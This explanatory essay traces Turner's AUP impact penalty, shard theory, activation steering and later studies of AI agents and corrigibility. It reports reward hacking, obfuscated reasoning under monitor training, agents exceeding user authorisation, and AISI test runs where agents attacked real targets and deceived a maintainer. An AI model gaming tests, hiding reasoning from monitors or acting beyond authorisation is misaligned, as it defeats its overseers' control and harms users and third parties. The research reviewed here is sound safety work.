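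The penalty also has no direct effect on an action until the agent tries it. When the agent in the table steps aside for a reward of 0.9, the probability of pushing falls from 33 to 22 per cent. The probability of waiting falls by the same amount, even though pushing would incur a penalty of 1.2 and waiting would incur none.

For a crate, this is only an inconvenience, since the agent can push it a few hundred times and learn. Designers can't let an agent practice taking over a country. The formula might give the takeover an enormous penalty, but training would never use that number, so designers have to hope that what the agent learned from smaller penalties carries over.

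Turner's argument also weakens the earlier worry that a highly capable agent would find the one catastrophic plan whose impact the formula measured wrongly. The agent would have to be searching for the plan with the highest penalised reward, and an agent that had merely learned to be careful would not try to exploit the formula's errors. The designers would have less reason to fear loopholes, but they would also lose the assurance that the agent cared about its impact. The proposal to lower λ until the agent does something useful depends on that assurance, because the theorem behind it assumes that the agent chooses the highest-scoring plan.

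The argument applies to some of the experiments more than others. Reward was the target for the planning agents in the five rooms. The agents that learned there without a simulator used a method that approaches an optimal policy with enough exploration. Turner's point applies most directly to SafeLife, where PPO trained a network by adjusting its actions. The systems that AUP was ultimately supposed to restrain would also be trained networks, so the essay matters more for the method's prospects than for its results.

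### Systems that do search for reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods in which the agent doesn't use a model of its environment. This excludes many systems. One commenter gave the example of AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves and favours those with a high estimated chance of winning. Since its reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it searches for reward in a fairly literal sense.

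Turner didn't expect this kind of search to produce a reward optimizer, though he thought AIXI, the theoretical agent he had in mind when he invented AUP, would be one. He guessed that the difference depends on how much of a system's computation at run time is search. Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "reward". AlphaGo searches for winning positions on the board. Its search can't include tampering with the computer that records the result, so it can't choose reward over winning.

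For AUP, it doesn't matter much whether the agent wants to tamper. A program that searches for plans with a high penalised reward will find plans that the penalty measures wrongly, even if it has no concept of a reward button. The same can happen with a language model if developers have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful but gets the top score by mistake. If the model writes only one answer, the user will almost never see such a mistake, but if it writes a thousand, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is harmful in this way, and the selection step will then pick it.

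Another critic argued that even the restricted claim fails, because an algorithm with no concept of reward can still train a network to pursue it. He described two slot machines, where the left pays 1 and the right pays nothing. A simple network with no input learns to choose the left machine because it pays. If the payouts then switch, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its choice.

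Now suppose the same algorithm trains a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next, and the network also receives its past rewards as input. The payouts switch from time to time during training, and they switch again after training ends and the parameters are fixed. The network chooses the wrong machine perhaps five times, gets nothing, and then changes to the other one, because it has learned to choose whichever machine is paying.

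This example shows that we can't infer what a policy does from the algorithm that trained it. It doesn't quite show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because doing the task and getting reward are the same thing here. But designers who thought their penalty would only shape an agent's habits might still end up with an agent that tracks its score and adapts when the score changes.

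A third objection is that, during training, an agent that understands its situation well will usually earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Suppose a grader makes mistakes on 10 of 1,000 tasks and accepts only a faked result on those. An agent that honestly completes every task earns 990, while one that fakes those 10 earns 1,000. Whenever the agent tries faking one of those results, the update favours faking. Turner would reply that an agent that already cares about the tasks may never try faking. Which side is right depends on how often the grader is wrong and how widely the agent explores, and both vary between systems.

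Developers also keep the algorithms that earn high reward, so over time they may select for methods that produce reward maximisers. Turner recalled considering this selection pressure and concluding that it was probably too weak.

### Whether the point was new

Several researchers said others had already made Turner's point. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective used to train it. One of them thought the paper contained the basic idea of Turner's essay. Eric Drexler had also written in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems are distinct from the agents they produce, and that rewards guide training but are not something those agents value.

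Turner acknowledged earlier work but thought he had gone further. In his view, the earlier writers still treated reward as an objective that the system might fail to adopt, whereas he denied that reward was an objective at all. One of them replied that they disagreed about terminology, since the earlier argument only made sense if training reinforces whatever computations are already there.

Turner also doubted that people who called the idea obvious had really absorbed it. He used himself as an example, since he had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning while believing that agents try to maximise reward. He later put this first on a public list of his mistakes, noting that he had spent thousands of hours on theorems about such agents. At least one reader, who had learned to repeat the terms from the 2019 paper without understanding them, said the essay had finally made inner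 alignment clear.

As the critics pointed out, researchers already knew about inner alignment when Turner published his estimates in 2020. He explicitly set it aside in one of them. In 2022 he came to see this known problem as central, rather than discovering a new flaw in AUP. He also found a way of thinking about training that made it hard for him to set the problem aside again.

### Whether language models pursue reward

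Turner's strongest reason for ignoring reward optimizers was that an agent early in training has no particular reason to think about reward. In 2022 he argued that it would be odd to expect such an agent to learn to put rubbish away because this leads to reward, or because the walls are blue.

In 2025, Turner added a note saying that he hadn't understood how language models would change this. Developers first train these models to predict huge amounts of text, including text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning, so a model can already represent the idea of earning a reward before it first earns one. Turner wrote that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about earning reward, and that whether it does is an empirical question.

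The most obvious evidence is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A coding model might make a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers. But it could do this because it is pursuing a high score, or because similar tricks worked in training and have become a habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judges in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that naturally arising reward hacking is likely to be "rote and reflexive", and doesn't expect most of it to come from a coherent goal that the model could satisfy in some other way.

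This is an expert opinion, not an experimental result. If it is correct, it fits Turner's account fairly well, since reinforcement would have built a habit of cheating without making a high score the model's goal. The cheating would still be a problem for users, because their tests would pass for the wrong reason.

The organisation's proposal also suggests how to tell the two motives apart. It would give a model a desire for a high score that is easy to satisfy. Users could then honestly tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so this desire would no longer affect its behaviour. If a model that cheats on its own initiative stops when someone credibly promises it full marks, it was probably cheating to get the score. If it carries on, the cheating looks more like a reflex, though the model might not have believed the promise.

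Reading what the model writes before it answers is another option, but training can make this reasoning misleading. In the summer of 2025, junior researchers working with Turner trained models with a monitor that saw only the final answers. The models' written reasoning came to look safer along with their answers. The researchers gave two explanations. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may come to write its reasoning the same way. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so that training reinforces both. Two countermeasures they introduced made the models easier to monitor in two of three settings without harming their performance.

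This result is a good example of reward affecting parts of a system that nobody meant to score. It doesn't show that the models wanted reward. But developers who look for reward-seeking by searching the models' reasoning for thoughts about graders may find fewer simply because training has hidden them.

### Many motives in place of one goal

With shard theory, Turner and Pope try to describe what reinforcement builds in systems trained by deep learning, and they apply the theory to human brains as well. They claim that a network makes decisions using abstractions it has learned, such as whether a sentence is about cars, and that parts of its decision-making become specialised, so that each is active only when certain abstractions are present. They call these parts shards, and they think the whole system's behaviour comes from many shards acting together.

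For example, to predict how someone will behave when they see their mother again, you would want to know how the last visit went, whether they are shy, and whether they are tired, each of which influences their behaviour somewhat independently. You wouldn't work out which action best serves their one goal in life. The theory also explains why people tend to care more about someone they can see. People probably learned to care about their friends mostly while they were with them, so a friend's presence strongly activates what they learned.

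AUP came from a different view, in which an agent has one objective and even a small error in it could lead to disaster. Turner thought that if AI systems have many motives, they don't need exactly the right mixture. The stronger their motives that favour human welfare, the more that welfare will count in their decisions.

This idea is attractive, but it depends on what happens when motives conflict. A highly capable system might notice the conflict and change itself to resolve it. Its concern for people might then survive as one consideration among several, or lose out entirely. Turner had not worked out how this would happen. In 2022, he quoted an earlier remark of his about how a broad but shallow value against stealing might bargain with other values. He had ended the remark by admitting that he couldn't give a concrete example and so didn't really know what he was talking about.

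### The mouse and the cheese

At the end of 2022, Turner moved from theory to experiments. He wanted to have a concrete effect on a fast-moving field and was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the first power-seeking paper, had also persuaded him that the best way to get people interested in a theory was to do something they couldn't and then explain how.

In early 2023, Turner and his collaborators studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. Shard theory suggested that the network would have learned more than one goal, each active in different circumstances. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the network seemed to have two competing goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the right-hand side of the maze.

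They then changed the network's activations while it was running. They first compared its activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the right. In another experiment, they set a single activation about halfway through the network to 5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding location in the maze.

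These interventions are better evidence than watching the mouse, because they show that the team had found something that affects its choices. Removing one influence left another in place, as shard theory predicts. But the network was small, and its training had made the cheese and the corner almost impossible to tell apart. A system with a single goal that was unsure which of them counted would also seem drawn to both. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training can produce several influences on behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether these would resemble the motives of a much more capable system.

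One critic thought even the maze result might depend on the training method. He predicted that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce a mouse that behaved more like a reward maximiser, because Dreamer's developers had worked harder on getting high reward. Turner was interested in betting on this. An experiment could settle that disagreement, unlike most of the arguments about shard theory.

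### From mazes to language models

Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes when he wrote down a 60 per cent chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his collaborators soon adapted it. They subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love", then added the result as the model wrote, which made its text more positive. In later tests on larger models, the method was better than existing techniques at making negative text positive and at reducing toxic language.

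This shows that researchers can change what a model writes by strengthening a concept inside it. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a model can write cheerful sentences without having anything like a desire to be cheerful. Turner finds it harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be than to identify those of a maze network or a person.

His later projects also try to shape what a network learns without relying on a better way to score its behaviour. Gradient routing lets developers choose which parts of a network learn from which data, so they can later remove a dangerous ability by deleting the part that contains it. Consistency training, which he worked on at Google DeepMind until September 2025, addresses models that flatter users or obey harmful requests wrapped in special text. Developers train the model to give the same response with the flattery cue or wrapper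 as it gave to the plain request. Neither method requires shard theory to be true, though both follow from his 2022 advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead work on what training builds inside the system.

In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct. He regretted that he and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the first ideas, so they never got far into the more interesting parts. He wished he had stated his claims as a neat series of propositions, which would have made them easier to criticise and helped him notice his own mistakes. He also thought he should have called it the "shard frame", because the word "theory" had confused people. He believed a formal theory was possible and hoped to supervise work on one.

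These regrets point to a real weakness. The claim that behaviour comes from many situation-dependent influences is difficult to test unless someone specifies what the influences are and when they are active, because almost any behaviour fits the claim afterwards. Turner had also become less committed to predicting which shards training would produce, since he expected the most important AI systems to be language models connected to tools, not networks with strong goals of their own.

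He did derive one falsifiable prediction from it. He thought a language model had learned various ways of conversing, including a truthful one that wasn't always fully active, so he expected that adding the right vector would make the model more truthful in general. His team tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the first version of the models, the vectors raised scores by more than 10 per cent while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. On the second version, prompting worked much better than it had on the first. The vectors couldn't beat it, and the team ended the project.

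In January 2025, Turner added this to his list of mistakes and counted it as slight evidence against shard theory and against his understanding of how models work. He also admitted that he had lost a bet, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had judged the approach more accurately than he had. "Slight" seems about right, because a defender of shard theory could explain the failure without much trouble. A good prompt may activate the same truthful mode as a vector, leaving the vector nothing to add. But the same defender would have claimed a success as support, so the theory needs sharper predictions before either result can count for much.

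## Whether a working penalty would be used, and for what

Turner's move to studying trained systems did not settle whether AUP would have been worth having if the formula had worked. He had asked other researchers this question in April 2019, prompted by a remark from Oliver Habryka, who had just recommended a grant for Turner's work. Habryka thought research on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and said other researchers he had talked to agreed.

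Habryka wanted people to read the grant as an endorsement of how Turner went about research, not of impact measures. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended it, or at least not such a large amount, if people whose judgement he trusted hadn't been excited about the work. Without their support, he would have worried about drawing attention away from more promising approaches and bringing dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

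### Objections that a perfect formula would not answer

Turner thought this pessimism could arise because measuring impact might be too hard or because even a full solution might not be very useful. He set a timer for five minutes and listed reasons that he agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise.

Several doubts about whether developers would use a working penalty concerned the extra computation and time needed to implement it. Training also takes longer if developers start with a very cautious agent and loosen the penalty slowly. The extra computing time in SafeLife was modest, but trying ten values of λ would take ten training runs instead of one if each value needed its own. A company racing its competitors has a reason to skip some of those runs.

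Turner also couldn't see how low-impact agents would lead to a stable future. He thought they would be most useful if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. In that situation, though, the first developer to allow too much impact, or to drop the penalty, "ends the game". Cautious developers would have to use their agents to make the world safe from everyone else's AI before that happened, but this would itself be a very large change of the kind these agents would avoid.

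Wei Dai, one of the researchers who replied, doubted that the agents would suit ordinary work either. He understood AUP as meant to prevent only catastrophic side effects. An AI that was safe only because of AUP might still cause serious lesser harm, so it wouldn't make sense to use it to invent a better widget. People would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of extinction, where lesser harm might be worth accepting. Together, the two objections leave the method few uses, because an agent with a loose penalty would be too risky for ordinary work and one with a strict penalty would be too cautious to protect the world.

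They apply much less to the modest aim of stopping a robot from breaking things. A customer whose robot smashes dishes will complain or switch to another brand, so competition gives manufacturers a reason to prevent such damage, but less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

### Losing control without a large step

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had raised a deeper problem, which Turner quoted in his question. Christiano thought things were most likely to go badly through increasingly powerful AI making the world change faster. People would understand less of what was happening and have to rely on AI to get anything done, so they would gradually lose the ability to choose where they were going. This might end in a sudden catastrophe, but he didn't think the cause would be an AI that had a large impact when people wanted a small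 one. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones.

If people hand work over to AI a hundred times, and each handover leaves them with 99 per cent of the control they had before, they end up with about 37 per cent of their original control. An AUP agent that brings about all hundred handovers is penalised for each, but it also earns reward for each, so every handover can still be worthwhile. If a hundred companies each have an agent that brings about one handover, no agent is penalised for more than one. If people would hand over the work whatever the agent did, the inaction baseline already includes the handover, so there is no penalty.

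Christiano described a situation in which people would need low impact. Everyone would have the technology to transform the world quickly but would have agreed not to use it, so their main worry would be transforming the world by accident. He thought people could sensibly plan for this situation, but that it was quite unlikely and would be unprecedented.

Turner's later view of responsibility fits this situation better than it fits a gradual loss of control. In a discussion of his 2021 interview, a reader asked whether low impact still meant anything if people would eventually use what they learned to build high-impact AI. Turner replied that this would be "on us", since the low-impact AI itself would have done nothing bad. That is a reasonable way to assign blame to an agent, but it doesn't help people who are losing control through a long series of their own choices.

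### The case for continuing

Some replies in 2019 gave reasons to carry on. One respondent doubted that solving impact measurement separately would bring a solution to alignment any closer, but thought the research could show how the problems fit together. Designers usually ask people which of two situations is better, but work on impact suggests asking how the situations differ, which could teach an AI what people pay attention to before it learns what they want.

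Krakovna pointed to a method that gets some of this information without asking anyone. People arrange the rooms they live in, so an AI that sees an intact vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that somebody has been taking care not to break it. She thought this method in effect learned an impact measure from the starting state alone. Her example partly answers Filan, who suspected that a workable impact measure would need as much human input as teaching an AI people's values, in which case designers could just teach it the values.

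Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought impact measures would be good to have as a backup if nothing better was available. He preferred mild optimisation, in which an agent doesn't push as hard as it can towards any goal. A mild optimiser might cause a catastrophe through negligence, while a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one, but he thought negligence was the more manageable problem. He also disliked giving people a setting that trades capability for safety and hoping they would choose enough safety. He would rather have a method that makes an AI both safer and more useful.

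### The dial

Two years later, Turner made a similar argument on AXRP. He imagined that developers had a working knob for how much impact to allow, but didn't know how to get enough useful work at a safe setting. "I expect that knob to get turned too far in that world," he said. He argued that competition would push developers to turn it up a little more. Many of them would also be deciding independently, which creates what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse: if any one of them can take a harmful step alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most willing to take it.

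Suppose there are ten developers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of setting the dial too high. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

Real developers' mistakes wouldn't be independent. If all ten relied on the same estimate of the safe setting, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one made the mistake would be only 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if no two ever made it at once. Competition could also raise each developer's 5 per cent chance, since a developer who sees a rival raise the setting has a reason to do the same.

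Regulation and coordination could change these numbers in several ways:

| Situation, with independent mistakes | Chance that at least one dial is too high |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, 5% each | 40% |
| Licences limit the field to three developers | 14% |
| Inspectors catch four out of five mistakes in time | 10% |
| Ten developers choose again every year for ten years | 99% |

An agreed upper limit would also help because developers would no longer lose business by being cautious. But somebody would have to check the settings, which would be difficult if each company used its own formula. The values of λ in the 2019 and 2020 papers, for instance, aren't comparable. A regulator would need a common unit of impact and access to the systems.

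The argument applies to AUP and to any other safety measure that makes an AI less useful and that developers can weaken on their own. How much it counts against AUP therefore depends on whether there is an alternative that keeps the AI more useful, such as Demski's method of improving safety and usefulness together.

### Turner's view in October 2024

Between 2018 and 2021, Turner expected a longer road to advanced AI, involving real robots and agents trained by reinforcement learning in competitive simulated games. By October 2024, he thought AI had taken a much friendlier path by learning language and, with it, many of the concepts people use.

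His old examples now seemed quaint to him. He found it hard to imagine a robot built on a language model taking a request to clean a room too literally and breaking the vases to finish sooner, but he could easily imagine one breaking a vase because it was too dumb to predict what its arm would do. AUP does little to prevent that kind of accident because the penalty depends on the robot's forecast of what an action will change. If the robot wrongly expects to miss the vase, it also expects no penalty.

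Turner wrote that the work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI, though it might one day. He wanted AI agents to check in with him before doing anything with a large impact, and thought AUP could help train them to do this if combined with value heads. A value head is an extra output of a language model that estimates how well things will go from the current point on.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Several value heads could estimate how well the agent could achieve different goals with and without the folder. If the estimates differed a lot, training could penalise the agent for going ahead without asking. For this use, training only has to build a habit of asking; the agent doesn't have to want a low penalty.

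Turner then cast doubt on his own suggestion, adding that perhaps you could just ask the agent to check in, and it would, and everything would be fine.

### Whether agents check in when they should

Evidence suggests that asking often isn't enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its user's authorisation. They turned these into 286 tasks and ran each with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. In one task, the user lets the agent read a forum to diagnose a programming error but doesn't authorise it to post there. An agent could post a reply and still solve the problem.

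The agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 per cent for the worst.

| Comparison | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Planted malicious instruction, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
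| Unauthorised action directly harmful, or not | 17.9% | 20.8% |

The results on consultation are the closest comparison to Turner's remark. Agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and the user rejected any unauthorised action they proposed. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They still went too far in about one in seven of those runs, so checking in doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within bounds. That rate was lower than in runs where agents didn't ask, but this doesn't prove that asking made the difference. Agents may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to see, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare agents told to check in with agents not told to.

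Agents probably do this less often in everyday use than the overall rate suggests, because every task was based on a known failure and put the agent under some pressure to repeat it.

The benchmark also shows a limit of Turner's idea, since an action's impact does not determine whether it was authorised. In one run, an agent looking for a sales target searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file. Reading the file changed nothing, so an impact penalty might well ignore it. Conversely, a user may want an agent to delete an entire archive, which a penalty would count as a large impact. Tasks in which the unauthorised action did no direct harm accounted for 36.6 per cent of the violations.

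Users rarely list everything that is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test which states the permitted scope in the prompt no longer measures whether an agent can infer it, because the agent only has to match its actions to the text. The specification in *SIGMA* (2026) gives general rules in plain words instead of a full list. It tells a model to choose the minimum necessary reading of a broad request and to confirm before running code that could have lasting side effects, though the model still has to recognise which code that is.

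Agents often fail to notice when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of 17 leading models, gives the example of an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that the seat is available before it cancels. The study found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), no trained version of the model learned to ask which contact the user meant when the name was ambiguous. The paper cites earlier work that attributes such guessing to training on text prediction, which teaches a model to fill in a missing detail instead of asking for it.

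The UK's AI Security Institute reported far more serious actions in August 2026. According to Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected.

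Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, presents the incident as part of a growing problem of control, but one exercise can't show that the problem is growing. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to see what an attacker could do with the agents. The results are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary assistant that has been told to ask first.

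They do raise a problem for any rule about checking in, because the institute wasn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in three earlier incidents at Anthropic, where a misconfigured test let models reach real organisations. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to believing it was in a simulation. An agent that believes this has no reason to ask permission, and an impact estimate from its own value heads might contain the same mistake. The oldest of the three models recognised that the systems were real and attacked them anyway, so recognising impact isn't always enough to stop an agent.

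None of this shows that AUP would do better. A fair comparison would give two groups of identical agents the same tasks, after telling one group to ask before high-impact actions and training the other with a penalty. It would count both violations and unnecessary questions. An agent that asks about everything would pass a test that counted only violations, but its users might soon approve its requests without reading them.

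### Penalties for language-model agents

Other researchers have tried penalties on language-model agents, mostly ones simpler than AUP. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for the outcome of a task and separately penalises forbidden steps, such as changing a file before reading it. On small system-administration and customer-service tasks, the penalty almost eliminated violations, and the agents still usually succeeded. On a harder benchmark, it cut harmful actions to about a sixth without reducing success, but the model rarely solved those tasks even without it.

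*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Some of the gain in safety therefore came from helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to let agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

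In both studies, the researchers knew which harm they wanted to prevent and could detect it. AUP was supposed to work without that knowledge.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* stays closer to the original formula. Several weaker models score each action an agent is considering, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. After each step, the system updates the penalty weight:

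$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the loss (for example, 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't), α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe steps cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate of violations near one in ten.

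The researchers tested this on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical choices such as lying and stealing. They ran each game ten times for 100 steps.

| Game and setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, no penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
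| *Pendragon Rising*, no penalty | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| *Pendragon Rising*, target 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| *Pendragon Rising*, always the default action | 0% | 250.0 |

The method hit its targets fairly well and kept much of the reward, both in the games and in a coding test where a stronger model sometimes had instructions to misbehave. But the games made the task easier because a language model labelled the violations in every available action, and the default was whichever action had the fewest. Designers of a real agent may not know which action is safe, and may not find out straight away that the agent has done harm.

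The same paper compares the adjustable weight with ordinary AUP in a grid where an agent must avoid harming wildlife that is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, AUP with a fixed λ of 0.2 did more harm than the adjustable weight, 88 against 61, and spent longer standing still. In winter AUP did less harm, 19 against 55, but visited only 19 cells, compared with 36 for the adjustable weight. The adjustable weight was therefore safer only in summer, and it used up its allowance of violations when the risk was low.

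This approach removes some of the overhead Turner worried about, because developers don't have to search for λ by hand. But each developer still chooses α, and competition can push it up just as it could push λ down. The guarantee is also for a long-run average, so λ rises only after something has gone wrong. According to the paper, this makes the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

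### AUP as one part of corrigibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives AUP a smaller role in a larger design. His assistant has five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact objective extends AUP to an assistant that isn't sure what state the world is in. Its penalty is

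$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|m_i'-m_i\right|$$

where *k* is the number of auxiliary goals, each scored from 0 to 1. Given what the assistant believes about the world, *m*ᵢ is the score it expects for goal *i* now, and *m*ᵢ′ is the score it expects after acting. Suppose one goal is a working off-switch and the other an unbroken vase. If an action would lower the assistant's confidence in the switch from 90 to 40 per cent and leave the vase alone, the penalty is half of 0.5, or 0.25.

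The formula treats doing nothing as leaving the world as it is. In a world that changes by itself, it would also count changes the assistant didn't cause. AUP's inaction baseline was meant to avoid this fault.

Nayebi weights safety so much more heavily than the task that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. If the mildest impact he wants to rule out scores 0.01 and task rewards run from −1 to 1, the weight on low impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. With AUP, designers could instead use λ to trade task reward against impact.

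In the simplest version, the assistant has one turn. It can act, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that an optimal assistant always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. Turner wanted this kind of check-in before actions with a large impact, but here it happens before every action. The assistant waits mainly because of the deference objective, which has the largest weight and gives 1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down. AUP adds a preference for reversible actions.

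Another theorem covers many turns and allows for errors in what the assistant has learned, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must be larger than 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The margin for low impact can't exceed that objective's weight, which is the smallest of the four, so *B* is more than four times the margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the assistant gives very little weight to anything beyond its next step. Even at γ = 0.1, the limit on the chance of failure multiplies the assistant's errors by about 1.1 billion over ten turns. For both reasons, the theorem provides little information about an agent that works for hours.

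Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a program could determine whether any given computer program will ever finish, by checking an agent built to misbehave if and only if that program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. He instead recommends checking an agent over a limited number of steps, which is feasible.

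His model includes a meter for the gradual loss of control that worried Christiano. It runs from 0 to 1, and each action raises it by an amount the designers choose in advance. A corrigible assistant may not raise the meter's expected level more than doing nothing would. This guarantee is also weak, because over 100 turns without any other failure, it allows up to about a 99.6 per cent chance that the meter passes 0.9. The designers also have to know beforehand which actions reduce people's control, and in Christiano's scenario people no longer understand what is happening well enough to say.
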